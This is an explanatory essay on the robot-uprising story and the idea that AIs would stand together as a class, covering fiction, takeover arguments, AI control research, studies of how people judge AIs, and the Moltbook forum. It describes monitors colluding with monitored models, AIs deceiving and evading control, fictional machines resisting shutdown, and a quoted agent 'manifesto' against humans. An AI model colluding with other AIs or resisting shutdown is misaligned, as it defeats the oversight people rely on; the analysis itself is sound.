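# The robot-uprising story and the idea of AI as one class

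## The claim that AIs would stand together

In a robot uprising story, machines turn on the people who built them. Science fiction has often returned to this plot since Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which manufactured workers revolt against humanity. The *Terminator* films and *The Matrix* (1999) are the best-known later versions. Usually all the machines are on one side and all the people are on the other. Some people expect something similar of real artificial intelligence (AI). They think that if AI systems ever turned against their makers, they would do it together, and that an AI that won would look after its own kind.

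The master-slave relationship dominates the stories people tell about AI, according to an essay in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. Čapek's word "robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. The same relationship appears in much older tales of artificial servants, such as the golden handmaids of the Greek god Hephaestus and the golem of Jewish mysticism, and in a 1950s advertisement that promised everyone robot "slaves" by 1965. The essay adds that many people presume AI research is working towards creating minds, which "will want to be free".

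A united revolt takes more than a wish for freedom, though. One unhappy servant might run away. To revolt together, servants must be in the same position, want the same change and help one another get it. Each of these is a separate claim about AI systems.

### Models, instances and digital minds

"AI" can refer to several different things, and it matters which of them is supposed to do the uprising.

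A model is a trained AI system. It is defined by its stored parameters, usually called weights, which are a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training and then keeps. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own conversation or task. If a million people open the same chat service one evening, the company's one model runs as a million instances. They all use the same weights, but an instance helping one person with a recipe for lentil soup has no access to the letter that another instance is helping someone write to a landlord. When the first person closes the window, that conversation stops while the others continue.

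Developers increasingly connect AI instances with one another. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) describes setups in which one instance assigns work to others or reviews what they have done. In one example, dozens of Claude agents collaborated to put Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running programs, instead of only answering questions.) How AI systems behave towards one another therefore matters in practice, whether or not an uprising is plausible.

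A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a name and much of their training, such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. "All the AIs" could therefore mean a handful of families, a larger number of models or many millions of instances. The choice would matter if AIs ever had a political voice. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a rule of "one AI instance, one vote" would give most of the power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. "Shutting down an AI" is also ambiguous. It can mean ending one conversation, withdrawing a model from service while keeping its weights, or deleting the weights.

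A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with what its developers or users intend, but it need not be hostile to anyone. In an AI takeover, one or more AIs gain lasting control over the world against human wishes. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* uses a narrower definition, which requires misaligned AIs to seize effectively all power. It excludes cases where they acquire that power by trading with people and largely keep their side of the deals, as well as futures in which simulated human brains hold an appreciable share of the power.

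Those simulated brains would also be digital minds, a term for any mind that runs on computers, whether an AI or a copy of a brain. A moral patient is a being whose welfare matters morally for its own sake, as most people think a dog's does. Researchers disagree about whether any present AI system is one. In Cassel and colleagues' summary of the debate, some argue that language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, could have a form of sentience or agency that would give them a welfare. Others hold that consciousness probably depends on being a living organism, and no clear evidence settles the question. Asking the systems may not help much. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that companies could train them to express a preference for servitude or to deny that they are sentient, whatever the truth.

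### The argument in four steps

The reasoning behind the picture of a united revolt can be set out like this:

1. AI systems share one situation: people make them, own them and shut them down.
2. That situation gives them common interests, and those interests oppose human ones.
3. Common interests make AI systems care about one another and side with one another.
4. So they will act together.

Conclusion: an AI that took power would free the other AIs, or at least spare them.

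The claim starts from a plausible premise, that AIs are in broadly the same position. A company decides what a model trains on, which tasks it may do, what restrictions it runs under and when to retire it. This is true of both chat assistants and systems that write software, and it is true across competing companies. Some instances may have pleasant work and others tedious work, but a person can end either.

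The stronger claim is that AIs have common interests, meaning that the same outcome would benefit all of them, as a roof repair benefits every tenant in a building. One candidate is an end to confinement, surveillance, modification and shutdown, which the AI welfare literature lists as harms on the face of it, as Cassel and colleagues report. People also rely on these practices to oversee AI systems. If these practices really do harm AIs, then the interests of people and AIs conflict here, and every AI would seem to gain if the practices ended.

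The same conflict could also arise over legal rights. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett anticipates AIs asking for rights such as owning property, making contracts and bringing legal claims. He argues that if people refuse, the AIs will have a reason to deceive them and evade their control. He proposes granting some of these rights to weaken the incentive for violent rebellion. Readers who accept that risk but reject his proposal could take his argument as a warning.

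The argument then moves from interests to feelings and loyalties. People who work under the same bad employer often come to care what happens to one another, and AIs are supposed to do something similar. Cassel and colleagues call this kind of care welfare regard, a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm another being, for that being's own sake. An agent with this disposition that counted shutdown as a harm might have a motive to shield other agents from it. Sympathy without action would contribute little to a revolt, so the argument also relies on solidarity, a readiness to make sacrifices for other members of a group because they are members.

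To act together, AIs also have to reach one another, agree on a plan and be able to count on each other to keep to it. Regard for others could matter a good deal here, because altruism can sustain cooperation where purely self-interested agents would not cooperate, a point Cassel and colleagues take from research on human altruism. They consider the danger more than hypothetical since a 2026 incident in which AI agents joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though they leave open whether regard for others' welfare played a part.

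The conclusion is about what happens after the revolt. An AI that had taken over the world would decide, as developers do now, which other AIs keep running, who may copy or alter them, and what work they do. If it sided with them, it would presumably end human ownership of AIs and unwanted shutdowns, or at least leave them running. This follows only if it still cares about the other AIs once the humans have lost. A coalition that lasted only until then would satisfy the fourth step but would not establish the conclusion.

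### Who relies on the argument

None of the writers named here defends the whole argument. People who fear a united revolt and people who find some comfort in the prospect of AI successors rely on different parts of it, which require different things to be true of AIs.

People who study the control of AI worry that AIs could act together. This worry does not depend on AIs being moral patients. A system without feelings could still have goals, and could help another system escape if training had given it a tendency to do so. Cassel and colleagues warn that regard between AIs could make misaligned agents more likely to cooperate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises a related concern that granting AIs more freedoms could make a coordinated takeover much easier, because they would start with more power.

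The survival of AIs after a takeover is a consolation only if they are moral patients, meaning that things can go well or badly for them. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, Barnett argues that future AIs are quite likely to be moral patients, and that if humanity died out because of AI, a valuable civilisation of AIs could still carry on. He writes that the death of every human being would be a devastating tragedy, but he does not think it would destroy all the value that the future could hold. He calls AIs "a new class of sapient beings" and predicts that people will live peacefully alongside them, adding that the outcome matters for the AIs as well, peaceful or not. He does not claim that AIs would be loyal to one another, but his civilisation has to be a good place for the beings who live in it, and a reader who already expects AIs to stand together will find that easy to believe.

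Some of the people most worried about AI also think that much of what is at stake lies in the lives of digital minds. One of the replies to *A reflection on the posts I have written* gives figures from a survey of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. In the survey, 22% of respondents agreed that most of the value they expect in the future comes from the experiences of digital minds or other non-biological beings, and about 47% disagreed. Among respondents who rated risks from AI a top priority, 37% agreed and 30% disagreed.

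Some optimism about AI doesn't depend on solidarity among AIs. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards the view that a person using AI to seize the world would be worse than an AI seizing it. He argues that developers reward AI systems for being honest and kind, and can monitor them far more closely than people were ever monitored, either as they evolved or in society, while the sort of human who grabs absolute power may well be vengeful or sadistic. He accepts that a takeover would itself be a sign that training had gone badly wrong, and he offers the comparison as a rough note. If an AI of the kind he hopes for treated other AIs well, its generally decent values would explain this without any fellow feeling among machines.

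### Why a mistake would mislead both

For people who fear a revolt, being wrong about whether AIs would stand together most immediately affects how they guard against one. AI control, a research programme that Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris advocate, aims to stop misaligned AIs from getting around safety measures, often by using one model to check another. According to Cassel and colleagues, the central way for such a method to fail is for the monitor to team up with the model it monitors. Someone who wrongly believed that AIs stand together would throw away a useful safeguard, and might watch for a general revolt while a single system did the damage alone. Wrongly assuming that the models won't team up is at least as bad, because it means relying on a monitor that sides with the model it is supposed to check.

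The dispute about legal rights also depends partly on whether AIs would act as one bloc. If they would, a freedom granted to any of them strengthens the bloc, and the worry about a coordinated takeover is a strong reason against granting it. Barnett's proposal looks much less risky if AIs are many separate parties with different aims, some of whom may have good reason to keep the others in check.

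People who are hopeful about AI successors could accept too much risk. *A reflection on the posts I have written* states that the value of a surviving AI civilisation bears on whether to slow AI research down. The more good people expect to survive a takeover, the less they will give up to prevent it. If they expect AIs to look after each other and are wrong, humans would have lost control of the world, and the AIs would not have the good lives that were meant to soften that loss. Some experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of forecasts, name misaligned takeover as a threat to the well-being of digital minds as well as to human safety.

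In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider minds that people could mass-produce, with stronger claims to resources and influence than any human's. Such minds could make up most of the beings alive, so a mistake about how a ruling AI would treat them could affect the majority.

Wrongly dismissing the argument can also do harm. Someone who assumed that a takeover would leave nothing of value, when in fact the AIs would have treated one another well, would overestimate the loss and might accept too much harm in order to delay AI. Barnett estimates in *A reflection on the posts I have written* that a pause in AI that set back major medical discoveries by ten years could contribute to the early deaths of around a billion people now living.

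## United and divided machines in later fiction

In *R.U.R.*, many separate workers rise together against the people who own them. Many later stories look much the same to their human characters, but the machines can end up on one side for quite different reasons. They may be individuals who have joined forces, as in *R.U.R.*, they may all be controlled by one mind, or they may start as rival systems and merge. Only the first is a class revolt, which depends on individuals trusting each other.

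An earlier account treats machines as a single kind but does not have them revolt. In 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin set out his theory of evolution, the English writer Samuel Butler published "Darwin among the Machines" as a letter to a Christchurch newspaper. Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, proposed that machines were a new kingdom of life, alongside animals and plants, and regretted that he knew too little to sort them into genera. People would go on feeding and repairing machines, each generation better than the last, until people were to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He ended by calling on people to destroy every machine at once. According to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, he worked the idea into his satirical novel *Erewhon* about ten years later.

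Butler's machines take over without a plan, because people keep finding them useful. Belonging to one kingdom also doesn't put them on the same side, just as foxes eat hens though both are animals.

### Servants who revolt

*The Matrix* (1999) is set long after machines won a war against people. The machines keep most of humanity asleep in pods, draw power from their bodies and feed their minds a simulated world, the Matrix. Morpheus, who leads a crew of escaped humans, describes AI as "a singular consciousness that spawned an entire race of machines" and can't say which side attacked first. By his account, the machines may never have been a class of workers. "The Second Renaissance", a two-part story in the collection of nine animated shorts *The Animatrix* (2003), later told their history.

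In "The Second Renaissance", people build a race of robots who are content to serve them. The conflict begins in 2090, when a domestic robot, B1-66ER, kills its owner after he threatens it, along with his pets and a mechanic instructed to deactivate it. At its trial, B1-66ER pleads self-defence and explains that it did not want to die. The prosecution argues that machines do not have the rights of humans and that people may destroy their own property. B1-66ER loses, and the authorities destroy it. Robots and human sympathisers then protest across the industrialised world, the authorities kill members of both groups, and governments set out to destroy every robot on Earth.

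The robots become a side only then, when the survivors establish their own country in the desert, Zero One (also written 01). Its economy flourishes while those of the human nations decline, and the human nations plan a blockade. 01 sends ambassadors to ask for admission to the United Nations. The UN refuses and later attacks 01 with nuclear weapons, and the machines go to war and win.

Of the stories here, this one gives the most support to the idea that a shared situation would unite AIs. One robot killed its owner, but governments punished all robots, so a robot that liked its job had as much reason to flee as one that hated it. A state of their own protected every robot that could reach it. The governments' attempt to prevent a general rebellion created the conditions for one.

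Even here, some humans side with the machines. They march with the robots and follow them to the desert. When the human leaders black out the sun to cut off the machines' solar power, some of these supporters offer their bodies as a replacement energy source. The machines accept, and then begin using prisoners of war in the same way.

*Blade Runner* (1982) depicts a much smaller revolt, by a few replicants, artificial people who have escaped from forced labour on other planets. Popular Science's *Rise, O Machines* describes their story as a slave revolt and traces it to panic about their short lifespans. Roy, their leader, kills the head of the company that made them after learning that nobody can lengthen their lives. The fugitives care about one another, but they have no plan to free the replicants still at work.

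### One mind with many bodies

In *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet, a computer network that runs American defence, decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war. *Terminator 2* (1991) gives it more of a motive, since its operators panic when it becomes self-aware and try to switch it off. After the nuclear attack, Skynet hunts the survivors with its own machines, including terminators, which are killers that pass for human. KQED accurately describes them as cyborgs "in the service of" Skynet, because a terminator has no grievance against people and never decides to join a cause.

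The human resistance takes advantage of this in *Terminator 2*, where it reprograms a captured terminator to protect the boy Skynet most wants dead. This terminator fights the newer model Skynet has sent to kill him. In a longer cut of the film, the reprogrammed terminator explains that Skynet sets the chips of units it sends out alone so that they cannot learn. Skynet apparently doesn't count on other machines to be loyal, even those it built.

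The film *I, Robot* (2004) looks much more like a class revolt. It is named after a collection of Isaac Asimov's stories, in which robots must obey three laws. The first forbids them to harm people or let people come to harm. In the film, a company sells a household robot, the NS-5, and keeps every unit connected to its central computer, VIKI. VIKI concludes that people are too dangerous to themselves to remain free, and that protecting humanity justifies sacrificing some individuals. It uses the connection to take control of the NS-5s and sends them to order everyone indoors.

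KQED sums up the plot of the film *I, Robot* as "a robot rebellion", but the robots that VIKI doesn't control oppose it. The NS-5s under VIKI's control tear apart older models in a storage yard, and the older robots try to protect the detective hero when he arrives. Sonny, an NS-5 whose designer gave him the ability to refuse orders, listens to VIKI's reasoning, finds it heartless and helps to destroy VIKI. The remaining NS-5s, which never had a grievance against anyone, then go back to being obedient household robots.

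Jack Williamson had already written a version of this plot without any rebellion. In "With Folded Hands" (1947), a single distant brain directs all the robots, called humanoids. They take over the world by following their inventor's instruction "to serve man, to obey, and to guard men from harm". According to the *Robots* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, they take this mission too literally, and make sure that everybody is safe and happy even if that requires permanent sedation or brain surgery.

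Critics can miss the difference between a revolt by one artificial mind and a revolt by many. Everything Is Horrible's *Revolt Against the Robot Revolution*, an essay on robots as stand-ins for enslaved people, describes *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015) as a film organised around a slave revolt. The inventor Tony Stark tries to turn a sentient AI, Ultron, into a global defence system, but Ultron throws off his programming and tries to take over the world. One slave does revolt, in a sense, but Ultron's army consists of bodies that he controls himself, and Vision, another artificial mind, fights on the human side.

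### Rival systems that merge

D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) starts with two machines whose makers are enemies. The North American government gives control of its nuclear weapons to Colossus, a computer deep inside the Rocky Mountains. Colossus soon reports that it has a Soviet counterpart, Guardian. The two machines ask for a link, then move quickly from elementary mathematics to results that no scientist can follow. When the alarmed governments cut the link, the machines fire missiles until the governments restore it. From then on, the machines act as one system and take charge of the world. In the 1970 film, the system tells humanity, "We can coexist, but only on my terms," in a speech quoted in Popular Science.

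Colossus and Guardian each guarded a nuclear arsenal for nervous politicians, but their instructions set them against each other. Their builders had some reason to think that each would hold the other back, and the machines removed that check by talking to each other. Researchers in AI control have a similar fear about using one model to monitor another. The plot only requires Colossus to find Guardian more useful as part of itself than as an opponent, not to feel anything for it.

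In Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), the United States, Russia and China each build an enormous computer, called AM, to run a war that has grown too complicated for people. According to the narrator, AM one day woke up and linked its three computers together, then killed everyone except five people. It has kept them alive and tortured them for 109 years. It hates humanity for giving it a mind and leaving it trapped, unable to use it.

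AM has a serious grievance against its makers, but when the story begins there are no other machines to share it, and none for AM to free or betray. Allies can still leave or cheat because they remain separate, but a merger like AM's leaves no partner that could do either.

### The victors of The Matrix

The machines of *The Matrix* stay together until they have beaten the humans, and then turn on each other. The first hint of this is in the first film, with Agent Smith, one of the programs that police the Matrix disguised as government men. While interrogating Morpheus, he takes out the earpiece that connects him to the other Agents and confesses that he hates the Matrix and wants to get out of it. The human rebels want the same freedom, but he plans to get his by destroying them. Because his earpiece is out, he doesn't hear that the building is under attack.

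The machine civilisation in the *Matrix* series began with a robot that killed its owner to avoid being deactivated. In *The Matrix Reloaded* and *The Matrix Revolutions* (both 2003), the machines delete their own programs when they stop being useful. These programs are supposed to return to the machines' mainframe for deletion, but some hide inside the Matrix, where the Agents hunt them. A more powerful program, the Merovingian, imprisons one of these exiles, the Keymaker, who can open hidden routes through the system. In *Revolutions*, two programs smuggle their daughter Sati into the Matrix because they love her and the machines would delete her for having no purpose.

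Smith also refuses to be deleted. He has escaped the machines' control and can turn anyone he touches into a copy of himself, including other Agents. By the third film he has copied himself over nearly everyone in the Matrix, and the machines can't stop him. They make peace with Neo, the leading human rebel, in return for his help in destroying Smith. The machines and a human are therefore on the same side in the trilogy's last battle, against a program.

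The machines don't stay united after the peace either. In *The Matrix Resurrections* (2021), so many people have left the Matrix that the machines run short of power and fight one another for it. Some want to attack the free humans and put them back in the pods. Others remember what Neo did for them and the peace they promised him, so they fight the attackers. People and machines then build a new city together. Meanwhile, a program called the Analyst solves the energy problem and uses his success to take control from the designer of the old Matrix.

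In "Matriculated", another short in *The Animatrix*, human rebels capture machines and put them in a simulated world the rebels have created, hoping that the machines will choose to help them. One machine does, and when others attack the laboratory, it defends the woman who captured it.

### The Cylons

The Cylons of the original *Battlestar Galactica* (1978) are robots that obey an Imperious Leader. People didn't build them, so their war against humanity isn't an uprising. In the remake (2003–2009), people built the Cylons, and the Cylons rebelled. Forty years after a truce, they return and kill billions. By then there are also Cylons that look human, which come in a small number of models, each with many copies. The copies of a model look alike and share a general personality, but they become individuals as they live different lives.

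Over four seasons the Cylons prove to be divided at almost every level, though at first they appear to be one side. The metal soldiers, the Centurions, belong to the line of machines that fought the first war against people. The humanoid models have since fitted them with inhibitors that stop them from thinking freely, so the robots who rebelled against their makers are servants again, this time to other Cylons.

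The humanoid models also mistreat each other. John Cavil, the first of them, destroyed the entire Number Seven line because he was jealous of it. When a Number Three learned a secret that he wanted to keep, he had her whole model "boxed", meaning that the other Cylons shut down every copy and stored their memories. He also killed the five older Cylons who had created him. When they woke in new bodies, he erased their memories and left them to live among humans.

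Civil war breaks out among the Cylons over the Raiders, fighter craft that can think for themselves. When the Raiders disobey orders, Cavil's faction decides to cut out part of their brains as a punishment. Natalie, a Number Six, objects and removes the inhibitors from the Centurions in the room, who immediately side with her and kill Cavil and his supporters. Dead Cylons download into new bodies, so Cavil returns. He pretends to give way, then springs a trap on Natalie's faction. The rebel Cylons make an uneasy alliance with the surviving humans.

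Even copies of one model don't always agree. Boomer, a Number Eight, takes Cavil's side against the rest of the Eights. In the spin-off film *The Plan* (2009), two copies of Cavil wait in an airlock for the humans to throw them into space. One has lived among resistance fighters and now thinks the attack on humanity was wrong. The other disagrees and plans to put him in storage once they are both in new bodies, so that he can't spread his opinions.

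### AI factions and wary constructs

In Dan Simmons's four Hyperion novels (1989–1997), the TechnoCore is a civilisation of AIs that broke away from human control long before the story begins, though it still advises human governments. It secretly uses human brains as computing hardware, so all of its members have some stake in what happens to people, but they disagree about what should happen. A faction called the Stables wants to go on living alongside humanity, while the Volatiles want to get rid of it. The Ultimates care mainly about building a far greater intelligence, even if it replaces the AIs that exist now. *The Rise of Endymion* traces the Core's ancestry to simple self-copying programs that lived as parasites on one another, which makes its members' lack of loyalty unsurprising.

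The machines in Martha Wells's *Murderbot* stories, which began with *All Systems Red* (2017), are much closer to an exploited workforce. Everything Is Horrible lists the series among stories that encourage readers to root for the robot underclass. The narrator is a security unit, a construct of cloned tissue and machinery that a company hires out as a guard. Each unit has a governor module that punishes disobedience. The narrator, which privately calls itself Murderbot, has disabled its own module, but it watches television serials rather than starting a revolution.

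In *Artificial Condition* (2018), Murderbot explains to the AI of a transport ship that bots and constructs can't trust each other because they all have to follow human orders. A human could order the ship to wipe Murderbot's memory, or order Murderbot to destroy the ship's systems. Human ownership, the shared situation that is supposed to unite AIs, divides them here. Unlike a factory worker, a construct with a working governor module can't refuse an order to attack a coworker.

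Murderbot forms attachments to individual machines. It reluctantly befriends a ship and frees another construct before they part. But it never comes to see constructs in general as its people, and it spends much of the series protecting humans it likes.

### When the machine is the oppressor

When Benjanun Sriduangkaew's novel *Machine's Last Testament* (2020) starts, an AI called Samsara already runs almost every part of life on its world. Samsara has many bodies, and its mind extends through the world's computers and into implants in the inhabitants. In Everything Is Horrible's reading, Samsara is the whole system that decides who works, who has status and who suffers, and is neither an underclass nor quite an overclass.

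Samsara gives its citizens plenty and everyone else scraps, although it has enough for all. It also sends armies to conquer independent human populations. The heroine, Suzhen, is an immigrant who became a citizen and now vets other people's applications. She has a good job in a cruel institution, and it makes her miserable. The important division in this world is between human citizens and human non-citizens. Samsara tells Suzhen that humanity "guides and shapes me in turn", and the essay concludes that its government is really just human rule. Suzhen and a warlord eventually replace this system with another imperfect one, which doesn't simply put humans back in charge.

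### Why people remember the united version

| Work | Date | What puts the machines on one side | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus* | 1966 | Two defence computers merge | Yes, to the end of the novel |
| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" | 1967 | Three war computers merge | Yes; no other machine is left |
| *The Terminator* and *Terminator 2* | 1984, 1991 | Skynet controls the others | Only until people reprogram one |
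| Hyperion novels | 1989–1997 | A shared break from human control | No; factions disagree about humanity |
| "The Second Renaissance" | 2003 | Governments try to destroy every robot | Yes, throughout the war |
| *Matrix* sequels | 2003, 2021 | Victory over humanity | No; programs and machines fight each other |
| *Battlestar Galactica* (remake) | 2003–2009 | A war on humanity | No; it ends in civil war |
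| *I, Robot* (film) | 2004 | VIKI controls the NS-5s | No; Sonny and older robots resist |
| *Murderbot* stories | from 2017 | Nothing; all must obey human owners | Never begins |
| *Machine's Last Testament* | 2020 | One AI runs the society | Until another system replaces it |

Machines that quarrel are easy to find, some of them in very famous series, yet "robot uprising" still brings to mind a single army with red eyes. Popular Science claims that the robot stories we remember are almost universally slave revolts, and that machine villains who have suffered no oppression tend to fall flat. The article offers no count, and it stretches the idea by treating Skynet and Colossus as oppression stories with the roles reversed. If a story qualifies whether the machine is the slave or the master, few robot stories could count against the claim. One of the article's own examples, HAL 9000, the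 ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, acts alone, so sympathy for the oppressed might explain why we remember a revolt, but it doesn't explain why we remember a united one.

The medium probably matters more, since the best-known versions are films. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes a long and varied tradition in print. Magazine stories of the late 1930s were often sympathetic to robots, and later writers gave them religions, court cases, boxing matches and many jokes. The killer robot made its most successful comeback in the cinema of the 1980s and 1990s, where *The Terminator* was influential. Such a film has only about two hours, and its main characters are people trying to stay alive. They see the machines from the outside and while under attack, when a machine's doubts about its orders would make no difference to them.

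Divisions tend to appear when a writer spends time on the machine characters. Smith's confession takes up a few minutes of the first *Matrix* film, and the exiled programs appear only in the sequels. The Cylon civil war comes in the last of four seasons, and Simmons had four long novels to set out the politics of the TechnoCore. Someone who knew only the poster, the first film or the opening episodes would think the machines were united.

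Summaries of these stories leave out most of the distinctions between the machines. Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over*, an extract from a book by Roslynn Haynes, describes a recurring film scenario in which a master race of intelligent robots tries to take over and destroy humanity. Its examples include *The Terminator*, the Cylons, *The Matrix* and *I, Robot*. They also include *RoboCop*, whose hero is a murdered policeman rebuilt as a cyborg, and the Daleks of *Doctor Who*, which are living creatures inside armoured casings. The list is reasonable as a set of films that play on a fear of technology, but it doesn't show that Skynet commands its machines, that the Cylons fight each other or that some of the robots in *I, Robot* defend people.

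Stories about divided machines show that the same starting point, machines that people made and owned, can plausibly lead to factions as well as to a united army. They aren't necessarily a better guide to real AI, since a television series needs new conflicts every season, and a civil war among the machines is an obvious choice after a long war with humans.

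## How the uprising story shapes what people and AI models expect

Films and books tell people stories about robots uniting against humans, and developers train language models on text that includes these stories. The stories could lead both people and models to expect AIs to side with one another. Experiments show that people judge AIs as a group, though they might do so even without such stories. Another experiment shows that training text about AI changes how a model behaves, but it didn't test whether models become loyal to other AIs.

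### Judging all AIs by one

If people thought of AI systems as separate individuals, they would infer little about other systems from one system's bad behaviour. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) tested whether people think this way. They ran two online experiments with adults in the United States and registered their hypotheses in advance.

In the first experiment, 720 people read about an assistant, either a chatbot or a human, in an office with an important deadline. In the bad version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software onto the company's equipment to have an excuse for falling behind. This disrupted its coworkers' work and got many of them into trouble. In the neutral version, the assistant downloaded ordinary software by the standard procedure and everyone carried on working.

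Participants then rated the assistant and the group it belonged to, either chatbot assistants or human assistants in general. They judged how likely each was to act well, how likely it was to act badly (for example, by breaking the law against orders), and how much moral concern it deserved. One bad assistant lowered people's opinion of the whole group, and the effect was about as large for human assistants as for chatbots.

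In the second experiment, 684 people answered questions about much larger groups, "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". The assistant was now called Ezal, a name that volunteers in a pilot study had found neither clearly human (like Jordan) nor clearly artificial (like XZ103). This time a bad AI damaged the standing of all AIs, but a bad human did not damage the standing of all humans.

On a scale from 1 to 7, people who had read about the malicious AI rated AIs in general as more likely to act badly (3.61 on average) than people who had read about the harmless AI did (2.51). The two groups' average ratings of humans were 4.15 and 4.05, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reading about the malicious AI also lowered average moral concern for AIs from 4.28 to 3.65, while the change for humans, from 6.59 to 6.34, was not statistically significant.

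Even participants who had just read about the malicious AI thought AIs in general were less likely than people to act badly. The double standard is that they were quicker to change their minds about all AIs because of one AI than about all people because of one person.

Manoli and colleagues tentatively explain this by outgroup homogeneity, the tendency to see members of other groups as more alike than members of one's own. Everyone knows both kind and cruel people, so one malicious office assistant does little to change their view of humans in general. Most people know far less about AI systems and find it hard to tell one kind from another. The researchers also suggest that people expect AIs to be competent and well behaved, which would make a misdeed more surprising. They tested neither explanation. They also excluded about 18% of recruits for failing a check on whether the assistant was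 a human or an AI, so the remaining participants may have been unusually attentive.

Research on mistakes also supports outgroup homogeneity. For *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants on the use of AI in government, in areas such as welfare benefits and law enforcement. Participants generalised an AI system's failure to other AI systems more broadly than they generalised a human official's failure to other humans. The researchers attribute this to people seeing algorithms as a more uniform group than humans.

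Some of this generalising is sensible. If one instance of a model makes a certain mistake, other instances probably will too, because they use the same weights. It is much less safe to assume that a system built by another company for another purpose has the same fault.

People who see AIs as alike also don't necessarily expect them to help each other. Similarly, most people think that any wasp might sting them, but few think wasps plan it together.

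However, robots do seem more menacing when they look like a unit. In *Threatening Flocks and Mindful Snowflakes*, Fraune, Nishiwaki and colleagues (2017) studied entitativity, the degree to which individuals look like one cohesive group. People found cohesive groups of robots more threatening than varied ones and viewed them more negatively than single robots, although they were more willing to interact with a group than with a single robot. Designers can make robots look more or less cohesive by changing their names, bodies and behaviour. Identical robots sold by one company could therefore look like a threatening group even if they had no loyalty to each other.

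### How much of this comes from fiction

None of these findings shows that fiction such as *The Terminator* is the cause. Manoli and colleagues asked participants how often they came across AI in stories, on a scale from 0 (never) to 5 (daily). The averages were 2.11 and 2.44 in the two experiments, close to the averages for using AI directly. The researchers used these answers to describe their sample and didn't test whether people who knew more AI stories were quicker to condemn all AIs.

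Even if such people were quicker, the stories might not be the cause, because someone who already distrusts machines may enjoy films in which machines are evil. Stronger evidence would come from randomly assigning people to watch *The Terminator* or a film in which robots disagree, and then asking them whether two real AI systems would cover for each other. Any effect on their answers would need to last well after the film to matter much.

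Outgroup homogeneity could produce the double standard without fiction, but it doesn't explain why people would imagine a revolt. Someone could think all AIs are alike and expect them all to be equally helpful, or equally bad at arithmetic. Stories may matter more here because they provide a ready-made account of what a group of similar machines would do. In early 2026, many people applied that account when they saw AI agents talking to each other.

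### How people read Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit, opened on 28 January 2026. Only AI agents were supposed to post there, while people watched. Within three days more than 150,000 agents had registered, and some posts under their names sounded much like a robot-uprising film. Mint's *'Humans are waste'* quoted one titled "The AI Manifesto: Total Purge", which said, "For too long, humans used us as slaves. Now, we wake up." Mint presented this as part of a plot against human owners, alongside a post in which an agent asked how to sell its human and said it was "asking for a friend".

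News coverage often described the agents as badly treated workers. IBTimes UK's *Your AI Assistant Hates You* asked readers to picture a digital assistant loosening its tie after a long shift and screaming that it hated summarising PDFs. The Express Tribune's *Moltbook Mirror* described an agent that threatened to sue its owner over unpaid overtime. This portrayal is close to what Marxists call class consciousness, in which workers come to see their separate complaints as one shared position.

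Talk of AI unions and strikes was the closest the site came to a labour movement. LRI Online, a publication about labour relations, wrote about it and cautioned that people might be steering the agents, but thought the logic of the arguments was "unmistakably human" whoever was typing. One widely shared thread summarised what human unions, including those associated with the AFL-CIO, already demand about AI in the workplace. Some members of those unions are worried about losing their jobs to AI.

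Other commentators cared less about grievances than about the agents' ability to work together. Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, called Moltbook "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. Observer's *Moltbook and the Humanless Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an opinion piece, took posts urging agents to "join the revolution" as a sign that developers were building systems to coordinate with each other. It accepted that the manifesto was sensational and that machines weren't waking up, but argued that coordination had always been the biggest danger. Coordination would be dangerous with or without a class grievance, but a call to revolution is poor evidence of coordination unless other agents act on it.

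It soon became unclear whether AI agents or people had written the posts on Moltbook. 404 Media reported that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site and post anything as that agent. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, many of the most popular X posts about the site were fake. Some newspapers knew about these doubts and still told the uprising story. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) had a headline about agents plotting to overthrow humans, although its opening lines mentioned that some people appeared to be role-playing as AI.

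Even without a break-in, a person could tell an agent what to write. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* pointed out that owners' instructions must have varied widely, starting from "Post about whatever you want". A manifesto would be far more interesting from an agent with that instruction than from one whose owner had asked for a manifesto, but the two would look the same.

### Who was behind the posts

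Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate posts that people prompted from posts that agents made on their own by looking at when agents posted. Many agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the forum and decide whether to post. A person, however, can prompt an agent at any time. Li therefore measured the gaps between each account's posts and divided their standard deviation by their average. The result is close to 0 for an agent that posts every four hours, and well above 1 for one that posts several times in an hour and then stays silent for two days.

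Li classified 9,838 accounts that had posted at least five times, counting scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced. Only 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, while 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between. Li also looked for the first account to post on each of six themes that had spread widely outside the site, including consciousness, anti-human manifestos and a religion based on crustaceans. None of those accounts was clearly autonomous.

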